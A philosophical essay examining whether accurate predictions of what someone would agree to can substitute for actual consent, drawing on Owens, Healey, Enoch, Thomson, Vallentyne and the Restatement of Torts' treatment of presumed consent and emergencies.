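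Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, explains how choosing differs from consenting on Owens's theory. Choosing something is mostly a matter of intending it, which a person can do without anyone else knowing. A person consents by intentionally communicating that they are hereby making it the case that an act would no longer wrong them. Healey's example is Derek, a hospital patient whose doctors think it best to operate. Derek has an interest in whether the operation happens, and a separate interest in controlling whether the surgeon would wrong him by operating. If she operates without his consent, she commits what Owens calls a bare wronging, which does not depend on any damage to Derek's health or comfort, or even to his control over his treatment.

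Correct predictions can give the colleague the same results as choosing for himself. If people take his books only when the machine predicts a yes, they take only books he would have lent them. He may even be better off, since nobody interrupts his lunch to ask. But his permissive interest is an interest in settling by his own declaration whether a borrower wrongs him. If a correct prediction released a borrower from her duty not to take a book, his character would settle this instead, even though he had declared nothing.

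*Shaping the normative landscape* (Owens 2012) opposes a tradition that Owens traces from Hume to Scanlon. According to that tradition, people who give consent really want to control, or at least anticipate, what others do, and their interest in rights is a by-product. If this is right, a world of perfect predictors would give people most of what they want from consent. Whether permissive interests exist therefore matters to anyone who wants to rely on predictions.

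Parmigiani (2020) notes in *Los intereses "permisivos" y el poder (moral) del consentimiento* that on Owens's account consent also cancels the duties that would follow from a breach, such as the duty to apologise or pay compensation. This suggests a way to test whether a correct prediction can replace consent. If the borrower met her colleague in the corridor with his book under her arm, an apology would make no sense if he had consented, but "Sorry, I should have asked" seems the natural thing to say if she had only predicted correctly that he would.

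### Doubts about permissive interests

Healey doubts that people have such interests. Usually, if someone has an interest in something, her life goes better when she gets it. Setting a man on fire wrongs him partly because it causes him terrible pain. Suppose Sally claims that singing a nursery rhyme on another continent would also wrong him, because he has an interest in people not singing. She has explained nothing, because nobody can see how the singing makes his life worse. Healey thinks Owens is in much the same position, and that the permissive interest is only a placeholder for what Owens set out to explain.

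In *The Power of Consent*, Healey describes a society that regards it as seriously wrong to look at a certain constellation without your consent. You learn that a group of stargazers has been meeting in secret to look at it. Having grown up with this rule, you might well be upset, but you would have no good reason to be. Owens can say that you have no permissive interest in the constellation, although you do have one in your body. Healey replies that we can only find out where people have permissive interests by looking at where consent already seems to matter, so these interests can't explain why it matters.

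Owens has answered critics of this kind. Healey quotes him as doubting that anyone could prove directly that human beings have an interest in knowledge or pleasure either. Owens argues that normative interests make the best sense of people's practices and of what they value. The reviewer of *Shaping the Normative Landscape* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds his solution intuitively appealing, but Healey finds it quite unintuitive and would rather explain consent by interests that everyone already recognises.

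Pallikkathayil's case gives Owens some support. Healey objects that Owens sees two wrongs where there is only one. On Owens's view, a surgeon who operates without consent would wrong the patient by acting against his permissive interest and, separately, against his ordinary interests. In the book case, only the first complaint is available. The borrower did nothing contrary to the colleague's wishes about where his book should be, but the colleague still seems to have a complaint. A permissive interest would explain it. Healey could fairly reply that the case shows only that the colleague minds, not how his life goes worse.

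Healey also objects that, for Owens, bare wrongings exist only where there is a suitable social convention. He finds this impossible to believe about rape, or about experiments on people who have not consented. It is easier to believe about borrowing books, but oddly, if a community got used to taking things on the strength of perfect predictions and no longer regarded this as wrong, it would apparently stop being wrong. Owens could still say that the members were worse off, because their conventions no longer served one of their interests. That would give them a reason not to adopt the new convention, but it does not rule out that prediction could take the place of consent if they did.

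Parmigiani has a different objection, that Owens confuses the general ability to consent with its use on particular occasions. Permissive interests may help explain why the ability is good to have, but to understand why someone uses it, we should look at that person's own reasons. The machine finds these personal reasons. The colleague would say yes because he likes the borrower and enjoys seeing his books read. He can have these reasons to use his power today without having used it.

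### Carla, Dan and the value of asking

Healey (2022) later offers his own account of why being asked matters. In *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, he criticises what he calls the Gate Opener Model, on which consent mainly serves to give people control over who may do what to them. He imagines a woman, Mary, who can put up a barrier at will to stop her husband, Ted, from making sexual contact, and who can also control whether such contact would wrong her. So she has both kinds of control that Owens distinguishes. But Ted doesn't recognise that he needs her consent, and something is clearly badly wrong with their relationship.

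Healey thinks Ted and Mary lack a shared understanding. Ted should treat Mary's consent as a limit on what he may do, both of them should believe that he does, and each should believe that the other believes it. The same is true of smaller matters. Suppose Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan treasures because his mother gave it to him. Dan could control where the book goes with locks and alarms. If he could waive Carla's duty by an act of will, he would also control whether she wrongs him. It would still matter that she asks, because then they would both understand that his consent guides what she does.

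Now suppose Carla has the machine. She takes Dan's book only because the machine predicts that he would say yes, so she is not ignoring his wishes as Ted ignores Mary's. But when Dan notices the book is gone, he can't tell whether she consulted the machine first.

Suppose instead that everybody knows about the machines, and that Dan and Carla both know she never takes anything unless the prediction is yes. They now share an understanding that she will not do anything he would refuse. Healey could answer that he meant a different kind of understanding, because Carla is guided by what Dan is like, not by anything he decides. He compares consent to traffic lights that Abbey controls and that she and Ben can both see. If somebody rewired the lights to a perfect predictor, they would show the colours Abbey would have chosen, and Ben would stop and go at the right times, but Abbey would no longer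 control the lights.

Healey says his account fits friendships and sexual relationships best and may not fit commercial dealings between strangers. He also warns that we can't simply infer the rules of consent from the value of shared understanding. So even if Carla and Dan lose something valuable when she doesn't ask, concluding that she wrongs him takes a further argument. Someone who thinks Pallikkathayil's borrower was merely rude could agree that something valuable is lost and still call it a matter of manners.

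Healey considers a similar reply about Ted, that Ted's fault is thoughtlessness or disrespect and has nothing to do with the rules of consent. He answers that Ted can avoid being disrespectful only if he lets Mary's consent guide him. People's interest in not being treated disrespectfully should therefore help shape those rules. This seems right about a marriage and plausible about a treasured gift, but its weight is less clear for an ordinary paperback in an office.

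### If the outcome is the same

A defender of prediction will ask what the colleague has lost. Dworkin himself gives some support for the answer "nothing". He discusses a doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man who would have agreed to it, and says the man "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have consented. Dworkin does not call this consent, and nobody could have consulted the man anyway. But his reason does not depend on the man being unconscious, and taken at face value it also applies to a colleague who is at lunch.

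An act can wrong someone without harming him, as when a stranger naps in somebody else's bed. But that reply is not enough here, because the bed's owner would presumably have refused, whereas the colleague would have said yes.

A good enough machine could also prevent many of the losses the owner might suffer. It can predict that he would want the book back by Friday, so the borrower can return it on Thursday, and she can check the prediction every morning in case he would no longer be willing to lend it.

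However accurate the machine is, some things are lost when she takes the book without asking. Her colleague hasn't lent her anything or done her a favour she can thank him for. People often enjoy lending things, and the machine predicted only that he would gladly have *lent* the book. He also can't ask for it back if he doesn't know it's gone.

These losses are small for one book, but they add up. Imagine that everyone he works with has the machine. For a year they take and return his books, his umbrella and his bicycle without asking him, always after correctly predicting that he would agree. He is still the owner in the sense that people leave his things alone whenever he would refuse, but he never decides what anyone may do with them.

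Some people might like this arrangement. If the colleague did, he could tell everyone to help themselves, and then they would have his permission. But the machine could also predict whether he would agree to the arrangement, and since he resents the taking of a single book, it would presumably predict that he would not. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a hypothetical yes is enough. He would say yes to lending the book, but no to letting people take his books without asking. If hypothetical answers count, it is hard to see why the borrower may rely on the first and disregard the second.

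To deal with the case, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would recommend on the colleague's behalf, given what the colleague is actually like, rather than what the colleague would do under hypothetical conditions. An adviser who knew that he hated people taking his things unasked would probably tell the borrower to walk down the corridor and ask him.

### A right that covers only unwelcome uses

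Perhaps the borrower never had a duty to leave the book alone. On this proposal, which came up earlier with the traveller and the car, an owner's right covers only those uses of his property by other people that he would refuse. The argument about powers doesn't count against the proposal, because if she had no duty, there was nothing to release her from. The proposal has some plausibility, since ownership does have limits. Owners can't forbid people to look at their houses from the street, for example, and Enoch grants that the content of property rights depends heavily on context.

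The borrower avoids violating her colleague's right to his book only if that right doesn't cover uses he would *agree to on request*. It isn't enough for the right to leave out uses he would welcome, because he doesn't welcome what she did. He would be pleased for her to have the book with his agreement, but he minds her having it without it.

But then, as with the traveller, asking would achieve nothing. If the colleague's answers are as predictable as the machine requires, it was already true before the borrower asked that he would say yes, so his answer did not release her from anything. The same goes for every granted request. Consent could make a difference only in strange cases, such as when an owner offers something he would have refused if asked.

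A defender could accept this and say that a yes only informs people that they had no duty. Manson's surgeon would then have made sense when he promised to take his patient's signed form into account. Bolinger imagines a world with rights of roughly this kind, and consent doesn't exist there.

Another test is to imagine that the colleague puts a notice on his door saying "Please ask before borrowing", though he would still say yes to everyone who asked. If his right doesn't cover anything he would agree to if asked, the notice makes no difference, and people may take what they like without asking. He could protect his books only by becoming someone who refuses. That is very hard to believe. But if people do have a duty to ask once the notice is up, then an owner can have a right to be asked even for loans he is certain to grant. Anyone who thinks this right depends on the notice would still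 have to explain why.

### Pens and sleeping passengers

Few people put up such notices, and hardly anyone asks before picking up a cheap pen from the next desk. In a similar example, which Enoch credits to Tom Dougherty, it seems permissible to wake a sleeping passenger at the last stop with a gentle touch, on the plausible assumption that he would have consented. (Tort law also has to deal with such trivial contact.) If that assumption is what makes the touch permissible, people already rely on predicted consent every day, and the only question is how far they may rely on it.

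Custom may explain just as well why borrowing the pen is permissible. In many offices anyone may use a pen that is lying about, so long as they put it back, and people who object keep theirs in a drawer. Someone who relies on the custom need not predict anything about the owner. To see which explanation is better, suppose the man at the next desk is secretly possessive about his ballpoints and would have refused. If borrowing is permissible only when the owner would agree, a colleague who borrows one wrongs him, though she has a good excuse. If the custom makes it permissible, she does not wrong him, at least until he tells her how he feels, and this verdict seems more natural.

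Suppose the machine is equally certain that the owners of a pen, a treasured book and a car would all say yes. Taking the car without asking still seems much worse than taking the pen, though taking any of the three would be equally acceptable if certainty were enough. With ordinary guesses, the greater harm of a mistake about the car could explain the difference, but this machine is never wrong. So people's relaxed attitude to pens must have some other source, perhaps custom, or stakes so low that nobody would bother to complain. Enoch himself thinks that in low-stakes cases such as the sleeping passenger, hypothetical consent may be only evidence of something else.

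Reactions to a machine that nobody has used deserve only limited trust. Healey similarly warns that intuitions about harmless wrongs may be a poor guide because such wrongs are so uncommon. People learn to ask in a world where guesses go wrong, and they may go on disapproving out of habit when a guess can't. This is a good reason to be cautious about the comparison between the pen and the car, and about the colleague's resentment. It matters less for the argument that a yes would never release anyone who had asked for it, because that argument doesn't rely on feelings about machines.

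The hardest owner to judge differs from Pallikkathayil's colleague in one respect. He would say yes if the borrower asked, and he wouldn't mind at all if she took the book while he was at lunch, but she still doesn't have his consent. On Owens's theory, he presumably still has a permissive interest, though he cares little about it, and she wrongs him in a way that wouldn't bother him. On Healey's account, the answer depends more on their relationship. Two old friends who stopped asking years ago may already have all the shared understanding they need, but by then each has more or less given the other permission.

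## The unconscious patient and hypothetical consent

A patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent before they give one, but they can't ask her, whereas the borrower could easily have asked her colleague for his book. Enoch begins his article on hypothetical consent with this case, and observes that it is natural to say the doctor may go ahead because the patient would have agreed if she had been awake. This case gives the strongest support to the idea that what people would agree to matters even when they haven't agreed.

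Enoch tests whether saving her life is enough to justify the transfusion. He adds a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist, whose church relies on prayer for healing and who is firmly opposed to receiving blood. Neither patient has consented or refused, and Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. He isn't sure that the doctor must let the second patient die, but he is sure that the two cases differ morally. The obvious way to describe the difference is that the first patient would have agreed to the transfusion and the second would not.

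The first patient has not exercised her power to consent, so her hypothetical consent can't release the doctor the way a signature would. It could still justify the transfusion in some other way, though there is a well-known argument that it can't justify it at all.

### Why the hypothetical yes seems to drop out

Enoch calls it the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the first patient, it goes as follows:

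1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. "In virtue of" is a transitive relation: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

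Suppose an unconscious patient would have agreed to treatment because she is afraid of dying and wants to see her children grow up. Those already look like good reasons to save her. A doctor who says "she would have consented" is only pointing to them indirectly.

Enoch considers several quick replies to the argument and is unimpressed by them. People ask what the patient would say if she were awake and well informed because she would then be more responsive to her reasons, so it is hard to deny step 2 by saying that nothing explains why she would have consented. Denying step 3 seems to give up too much. A more promising reply is that "in virtue of" changes its meaning between steps. A patient's motives might cause her to agree without being good reasons for anything, and a causal link in step 2 may not connect with a moral link in step 1. Enoch mostly avoids this difficulty by concentrating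 on cases where the underlying reasons are good.

Hypothetical consent can still serve as evidence under this argument. Enoch compares it to the question "What would Jesus do?", which a Christian can find useful without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. But people who appeal to what the patient would have said usually mean it as more than evidence.

He adds a dilemma, based on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between will-based and reason-based theories of political consent. On will-based theories, consent matters because it shows that a person's will is engaged; on reason-based theories, it matters because it shows that the person has the right reasons. On the first view, the patient's hypothetical consent shows only that her will *would* have been engaged. On the second, her reasons can justify the transfusion without her consent. A defender of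 hypothetical consent therefore has to find some part of the patient's actual will that persists while she is unconscious.

### David under the tree

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) rejects hypothetical consent altogether. In her example, a tree has crushed David's leg and knocked him out, and he will live only if a doctor amputates at once. She calls his hypothetical consent an "epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product that makes no moral difference, and she thinks it need not be present.

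She argues for this with two examples. A man might be ready to let you cut his throat because he has the mad idea that he killed Cock Robin and deserves to die. His readiness doesn't make killing him permissible, so hypothetical consent is not sufficient. And if the doctor could shake David awake, David might be in too much pain to think clearly, and refuse consent. The doctor could hardly conclude that she must let him die, so hypothetical consent is not necessary either.

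Neither example is decisive. The deluded man's actual consent wouldn't be valid, so we should expect his hypothetical consent to fail too. David would not be competent to decide when he refused. A defender of hypothetical consent can say the test is whether a person would *validly* consent when calm and able to think.

Thomson anticipates this kind of reply in a footnote about political theory. When theorists find that some real people would reject their rules, they add conditions, such as being clear-headed and free of envy, until everyone agrees. She suspects that they expect this agreement only because the rules really benefit everyone, in which case the benefit, rather than the agreement, justifies the rules. This is a good objection to conditions chosen to produce the right answer, but it is weaker against the condition that David be calm and awake, because a Christian Scientist in that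 state would still refuse the amputation.

On Thomson's account, the doctor may amputate because doing so is good for David on balance. But if David is a deeply committed Christian Scientist, she thinks the operation is such a gross invasion that it is bad for him on balance, even though he would live. Enoch finds this implausible, because surviving might well be good for the believer. The believer might even admit this, since a religion can forbid an act without implying that its results are bad. Thomson concedes that the belief itself may be what stops the doctor, rather than any harm from acting against it. This concession allows a patient's convictions to count in their own right.

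In another footnote, Thomson reports a puzzle from the philosopher Mark Johnston. Suppose David has only a passing interest in Christian Science. The doctor may operate if David is unconscious, but not if he is awake and in full possession of his faculties and refuses because of that interest. She has no explanation for the difference. It will be hard to explain with a theory based only on what is good for David, since the operation seems just as good for him in both cases.

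### Many reasons for one answer

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He draws an analogy with the sciences, where biological properties depend on chemical ones, which depend on physical ones. Chemistry clearly explains some things in biology, so this kind of dependence doesn't prevent the middle level from explaining anything. For example, several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a cell absorbs the substance because it is soluble, and any of those structures would have served equally well, then solubility is a better explanation than the particular structure, which adds only irrelevant detail.

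Hypothetical consent could be like solubility, which explains why substances dissolve even though different substances are soluble for different reasons. The patient might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death, obeyed doctors blindly, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in roughly all and only the cases where she would have agreed, whatever her motive, then the fact that she would have agreed is part of the justification. Enoch also suggests that the reasons may apply to different people. Her love of life is a reason for her to accept the blood, but the fact that she would have accepted it might be what makes it permissible for the doctor to give it.

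The comparison shows only that hypothetical consent *could* make a moral difference. Enoch acknowledges this, and he expects some kinds of hypothetical consent to make none. Asking whether a citizen would have consented to the state if he had been rational may already be asking about the reasons for consent, so those reasons could provide the whole justification. By contrast, Enoch thinks we may not care *why* someone would agree if he were awake or well informed. In his example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and can't understand your warning. You may be justified in holding him back because he would change his plans if he knew of the danger, whatever his reason for wanting to stay alive.

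Thomson could point out that all the motives on the list belong to patients whose lives the transfusion will save. Their common feature might be this benefit rather than their hypothetical consent. To separate the two, we need patients who would benefit equally but give different answers, or who would give the same answer for very different reasons.

### Needles and convictions

Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need blood but would refuse it if they were awake: a man who is terrified of needles and a committed Christian Scientist. He judges that the doctor may treat the man who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic.

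Their hypothetical answers can't explain this judgment, because both would say no. Asking what they would want if they were rational doesn't help, since we can suppose that rationality would remove both the fear and the faith. How they would feel afterwards can't explain it either, since the believer might be happy to have survived if her religion forbids her to accept blood but doesn't teach that having received it is bad.

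Enoch's own explanation is that the believer's refusal is deeper than the anxious man's. He makes this more precise with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle, but he may also want to be rid of that desire, or at least want it not to decide what he does. The believer wants to refuse blood and wants to go on being someone who refuses it. Treating her against this conviction is, in Enoch's words, "an assault on her very self". The main obstacle to treating the anxious man therefore disappears when he faints, while a serious obstacle to treating the believer remains even if she faints.

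This seems right about the two patients, but it creates a problem for hypothetical consent. The multiple-reasons reply works only if the transfusion is permissible in roughly all and only the cases where the patient would agree. The anxious man would not agree, and Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him anyway. So whether the doctor may treat the patients seems to depend on their deep commitments and, once again, not on what they would say if asked.

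Enoch's first answer is that the two explanations are very close, because respecting someone's deep commitments is much the same as treating her as she would agree to be treated under suitable conditions. The doctor presumably thinks Christian Science is mistaken, but she withholds the blood because this patient is deeply committed to refusing it. The same reason would apply to a Jehovah's Witness. Enoch's second answer, to anyone who still insists that only the commitments matter, is that he no longer cares which explanation we accept.

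His other answer is the case of a man who is as committed to Christian Science as anyone but would give in to temptation and ask for blood if he were about to die. If he is awake and asks, Enoch thinks the doctor should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch admits he has no clear view of what to do, but thinks the case may differ both from one where the believer would hold firm and from one where the patient has no such beliefs. If so, hypothetical consent makes some difference of its own. This support is weak because it rests on an intuition that Enoch himself describes as unclear. The man also might not be acting out of weakness, since someone who asks for blood at the last moment may have found out that he cares more about living than about his church.

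Enoch mentions in a footnote a patient who deeply wants the blood transfusion but thinks her religion forbids her to *consent* to it, though not necessarily to receive it. She is almost the reverse of the colleague with the book. She would say no if asked, but she may well hope that nobody asks, so an accurate prediction of her answer would leave out what she most wants. Enoch doesn't know what the doctor should do for her.

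### The daughter who keeps the salt

Consent protects more than the commitments of unconscious patients. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but it is his body and his life, and he insists. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake. He calls this side of autonomy sovereignty, which means having the last say on a matter. He calls the other side non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments. He later discovered that the bioethicists Daniel Brudney and John Lantos had drawn much the same distinction in 2011.

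Enoch approaches the question of whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent by asking why actual consent matters. If it matters for the sake of non-alienation, the purpose is for what happens to a person to fit her deep commitments. This is possible even if she never makes a decision, so hypothetical consent can sometimes serve the purpose as well as actual consent does. If consent matters for the sake of sovereignty, the purpose is for *her* decision to settle the matter, and hypothetical consent can't serve that purpose because she hasn't made a decision.

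The salt example is an imperfect test of predicted consent, because Enoch has asked for the salt and his daughter overrides a decision he has made. Someone who relies on a correct prediction doesn't override any decision, because the other person hasn't made one. If the daughter correctly predicted how much salt he would want and seasoned his soup before he sat down, few people would say she had seriously violated his autonomy. The general argument still applies to her, since he had no say in the seasoning, but the original example makes the argument look more obvious than it is.

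Enoch also admits that sovereignty may sometimes require people to look beyond what someone has done. If a composer has made a slip in a score, correcting it may respect her sovereignty. But if she insists that the note is right, nobody can claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it.

The distinction explains why hypothetical consent seems worthless in some settings and not in others. If a woman has refused sex, the fact that she would have agreed under other conditions can't make it permissible, even if her refusal came from a desire she doesn't endorse. Enoch thinks this is because people care strongly about having the final say over sex. He allows for possible exceptions when nobody has refused, such as waking a long-term partner with a touch that would need consent between other people.

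Enoch draws a similar conclusion about politics. Philosophers have long argued that a state has legitimate authority over citizens who never agreed to it because they would have agreed if they were rational. He calls such theories hopeless, since citizens care about who gets to decide. A dictatorship whose every law matched its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. The example is convincing, but it doesn't quite show that every citizen has to consent. The dictator's subjects have no say, and a vote might give them one even if they never agreed to the state's authority. A defender of hypothetical consent could use it to justify the state and rely on elections to give citizens their say.

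Enoch's distinction also suggests an answer to Thomson's puzzle about the man flirting with Christian Science. When he is awake and refuses, he exercises his sovereignty, and it doesn't matter how shallow his reason is. While he is unconscious, there is no refusal to respect, and his interest in Christian Science is too slight to be a deep commitment.

### Unconscious, but still in charge

That answer leaves it unclear what happens to the patient's sovereignty when she loses consciousness. Enoch says only that talk of sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way. Perhaps she has no claim to the final decision while she is unable to make one, or perhaps she keeps the claim but can't exercise it.

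Thomson thinks it "a hard saying that we lose our rights when we become unconscious", and she is surely right. It is wrong to have sex with an unconscious stranger even if a perfect machine predicts that she would have agreed. Enoch explains the wrong of sex without consent by the importance of sovereignty, so on his own theory an unconscious person's sovereignty must still count for something. He does point out that a doctor giving a transfusion acts for the patient's benefit, and that in sex people may want a positive attitude from each other and not merely the absence of an objection. But these differences concern what the other person is doing, so they don't show that the patient's authority over her body has lapsed.

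Thomson makes a similar point about amputation. A doctor who wants to cut off David's leg to save another man's life needs David's permission, so the doctor may not proceed if David is unconscious, unless the operation will save David's own life. Thomson thinks that even then the doctor infringes David's claim that nobody cut off his leg. But she also thinks that a claim is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for its holder. Infringing David's claim is good for him, so she accepts the odd result that its stringency is negative. That explains why the doctor needs no further benefit to justify operating. If David is awake and able to answer, the doctor must still ask him.

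The patient's sovereignty also need not stop the doctor because the doctor can't leave the decision to her. The borrower could wait for the owner to decide about the book, but the patient will die without the blood before she can decide whether to accept it. Whatever the doctor does, someone else determines whether she lives. Withholding the blood would avoid interfering with her body, but it wouldn't let her decide. The doctor can now serve her autonomy only by choosing the outcome that fits her commitments.

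Medical practice also seems to assume that patients keep their authority when they lose capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the rules for patients who lack decision-making capacity are similar in spirit to the ordinary consent requirement, and they pass the authority to consent to the patient's advance directive or to a proxy. There would be little point in passing on an authority the patient had already lost.

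Vallentyne's lecture notes, *Rights and Wronging*, give a general rule for when hypothetical consent can replace actual consent. If it is reasonably possible to ask a person for consent, that is, permissibly and without much burden on either side, then only her actual, valid consent authorises others to intrude on her rights. Otherwise, her hypothetical consent can authorise the intrusion. If she would neither consent nor dissent, and has not already refused, whether the intrusion is authorised depends on her interests. On this view, a doctor wrongs an unconscious Jehovah's Witness by giving her a transfusion she would refuse, even if she has never said anything about transfusions and it is in her best interest.

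Vallentyne bases hypothetical consent on the stable beliefs and values a person had when she was last autonomous. The imagined patient has unlimited time to reflect, and she learns what the doctor believes about her interests but need not accept it. So it doesn't matter that David would refuse if woken in agony. Vallentyne also lets hypothetical consent override an earlier refusal. Suppose a patient refused transfusions for fear of AIDS but would change her mind if she learned that hospitals now test blood. If nobody can tell her about the testing, then on his view she has authorised a transfusion. He concedes that this goes beyond standard practice and that doctors should act on it only with very strong evidence.

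Vallentyne's rule permits too much. Suppose surgeons notice a harmless mole on an anaesthetised patient who will be awake in an hour, and they correctly predict that she would want it removed. The rule depends on whether it is *currently* possible to ask her, and while she is under anaesthetic it is not. Read literally, the rule therefore lets the surgeons remove the mole if she would consent, even though they could easily wait and let her decide. A better rule would let hypothetical consent replace actual consent only when nobody can ask the person before it is too late.

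### Whether the last say is valuable in itself

All this assumes that sovereignty is worth having. Enoch leaves open that it matters only because people who make their own decisions usually live by their own commitments. If that is its whole value, a perfect forecast would leave little reason to value sovereignty. Others could use the forecast to treat each person in line with that person's deepest commitments, and nobody would lose anything by never being consulted.

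Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, reports that the philosopher Mikhail Valdman denies that anything like sovereignty has value. Enoch replies with examples, including one in which he is deeply committed to a diet but can't resist a dessert, and his son takes it away. His life now fits his commitments better, but if he insists on having the dessert and the son won't give it back, the son offends against his autonomy. Someone who agrees with Valdman has to say that the son has only increased his father's autonomy, which is hard to believe. The offence doesn't seem to disappear when we remember that the son is right about what his father wants. This counts against a sceptic who suggests that we react this way because people who make such decisions for us are often wrong about what we want.

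A more serious difficulty is that saying forecasts can't replace consent because they fail to respect sovereignty comes close to repeating the claim. Enoch (2020) concedes in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that being sovereign over a matter and having the power to consent to it are close to identical. Healey made a similar complaint about Owens's permissive interest. Enoch thinks some circularity is unavoidable here, because the importance of consent is near the bedrock of morality. That may be so, but it gives a sceptic little reason to change his mind.

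Walker (2020) finds two common explanations in medical ethics of why choosing for oneself is valuable. Choosing helps people get the outcomes they want, and it is a way of enacting their autonomy. Somebody else could use a perfect forecast to get a patient the outcomes she wants, but she can't enact her autonomy through that person's decision.

Enoch's later work on nudging, or steering people's choices by changing how options are presented, develops the second explanation. The published version, *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024), describes full autonomy as a kind of achievement. A person's life must fit her commitments *because* she had the last say, and having both without that connection isn't enough. Similarly, a student who guesses the right answer in an exam hasn't shown that she knows it. If doctors ran a conscious patient's treatment entirely on correct forecasts, it would match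 her values, but she would have had no part in making it do so. Sovereignty therefore has a value that a forecast can't supply, at least for anyone who thinks it matters to run one's own life as well as to have it go as one would wish.

### What a forecast tells the doctor

An accurate forecast is still very useful in the emergency room. A doctor can't tell from a patient's injuries that she is a Christian Scientist, and would give her the blood if he considered only the medical benefit. Even Thomson should want a forecast here, because on her view the operation is permissible only if nothing else about the patient outweighs saving the patient's life. A predicted refusal would give the doctor reason to look for a conviction that does.

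But the doctor first has to decide which hypothetical answer she wants predicted. A perfect machine could predict what the patient would say if woken in agony, after a calm conversation, or after a month's reflection, and these answers may differ. The answer can also depend on when the patient is imagined being asked. In a version of the trolley problem that Thomson discusses, workmen draw lots each day for their places on a railway track. Early in the morning, they would all agree that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five of them and towards one. By three in the afternoon they know their places, and the man alone on the side track would no longer agree. Both predictions are correct, so, as with the book, a more accurate machine would not help to choose between them. Anyone who designs a tool to predict treatment choices also has to decide which hypothetical answer it should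 predict.

The doctor also can't simply follow the predicted answer. If Enoch is right, she may treat the man who fears needles even though he would refuse, and she should hesitate to treat the weak-willed believer even though he would agree. In both cases she needs to know what the patient cares about most deeply, and his predicted answer is only evidence of that.

Finally, suppose the first patient wakes up while a nurse is hanging the bag of blood. She is lucid, and there is time for a short conversation. The prediction that she would agree is just as accurate as it was a minute ago, but the doctor now has to ask her.

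## The tap on the shoulder in American tort law

Ellen is at the cinema, and Roberta, a stranger in front of her, has her phone on. Ellen taps Roberta on the shoulder from behind and asks her to turn it off. Ellen doesn't know that Roberta's shoulder is injured, and the tap makes the injury worse. The example comes from Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, which considers when consent prevents people from suing over contact or confinement.

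At first sight, Ellen has committed a battery. *A Negligence Claim for Rape*, which one of the drafters of the current rules co-wrote, quotes their definition: a person commits battery by intentionally causing a contact with someone else, if the contact causes bodily harm or is offensive. In most American jurisdictions, she need only intend the contact, not any harm. According to the overview in the American Law Institute's *Torts*, plaintiffs can often recover at least nominal damages for torts of this kind without proving physical or emotional harm, so showing that an offensive touch did no damage would not be a defence.

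Ellen meant to touch Roberta, and the touch hurt Roberta. Ellen can't say that Roberta agreed, because Roberta didn't know she was there. Ellen wasn't saving a life, as the doctor with the unconscious patient was, and she could have leaned forward and said "excuse me" instead. Simons still thinks Ellen isn't liable, because of what he calls presumed consent.

Simons was the chief drafter of the part of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on battery, assault and false imprisonment. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. The Institute says its members approved the general sections on consent in 2019 and the section on emergencies in 2021. It announced the official volume in *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026). Simons's article quotes an earlier draft, and some of the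 later changes matter for prediction.

### Four ways to avoid liability

Under the approved list in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, any one of four categories protects the defendant: actual consent, apparent consent, presumed consent and the emergency doctrine.

A person actually consents to an act if she is willing to permit it, even if she doesn't welcome it. In one of Simons's examples, a host invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of obligation, hoping he will decline. The acquaintance comes, but he isn't trespassing. Tort law doesn't require people to communicate this willingness, so it fits the mental-state account on that point. Courts can infer willingness from conduct, as when a patient turns up for her annual physical examination.

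The best-known case of apparent consent is *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (Massachusetts, 1891). A ship's passenger held out her arm and received a vaccination she did not want, and the court found no liability. In Simons's version, the passenger has told a friend that she is unwilling, but stands in line and holds out her arm to the ship's nurse, who reasonably believes that she agrees. Simons thinks the nurse has still wronged her, just as someone wrongs an innocent man by hitting him after reasonably mistaking him for an attacker. Tort law protects the nurse because people need to rely on reasonable appearances.

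Simons separates actual from apparent consent by imagining that the plaintiff takes a truth serum after the event and is asked whether she was willing at the time. If she says yes, she actually consented. If she says no, but a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have thought she was willing, the consent was apparent. Neither category covers Ellen, because Roberta would presumably answer that she hadn't been thinking about taps at all, and Ellen never supposed otherwise.

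Presumed consent applies to cases like hers, where the defendant knows that the other person has not agreed, typically because they are asleep or taken by surprise. In one of Simons's examples, a camper puts a sleeping bag over an acquaintance who is shivering in his sleep. In another, a camper padlocks a sleeping companion in a cabin for a few minutes, to keep him safe while the camper goes to deal with some drunken neighbours. Simons also uses presumed consent to explain why someone may wake the sleeping train passenger.

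The emergency doctrine covers more drastic acts. A pedestrian stops in the middle of a street to read a text message. Another man sees a car coming and tackles him, breaking the pedestrian's arm. The rescuer isn't liable if he reasonably believed that the tackle was necessary to reduce a risk to the pedestrian's life or health, that this risk substantially outweighed the pedestrian's interest in not being tackled, and that there was no time to get consent. He must also have had no reason to believe that the pedestrian would have refused.

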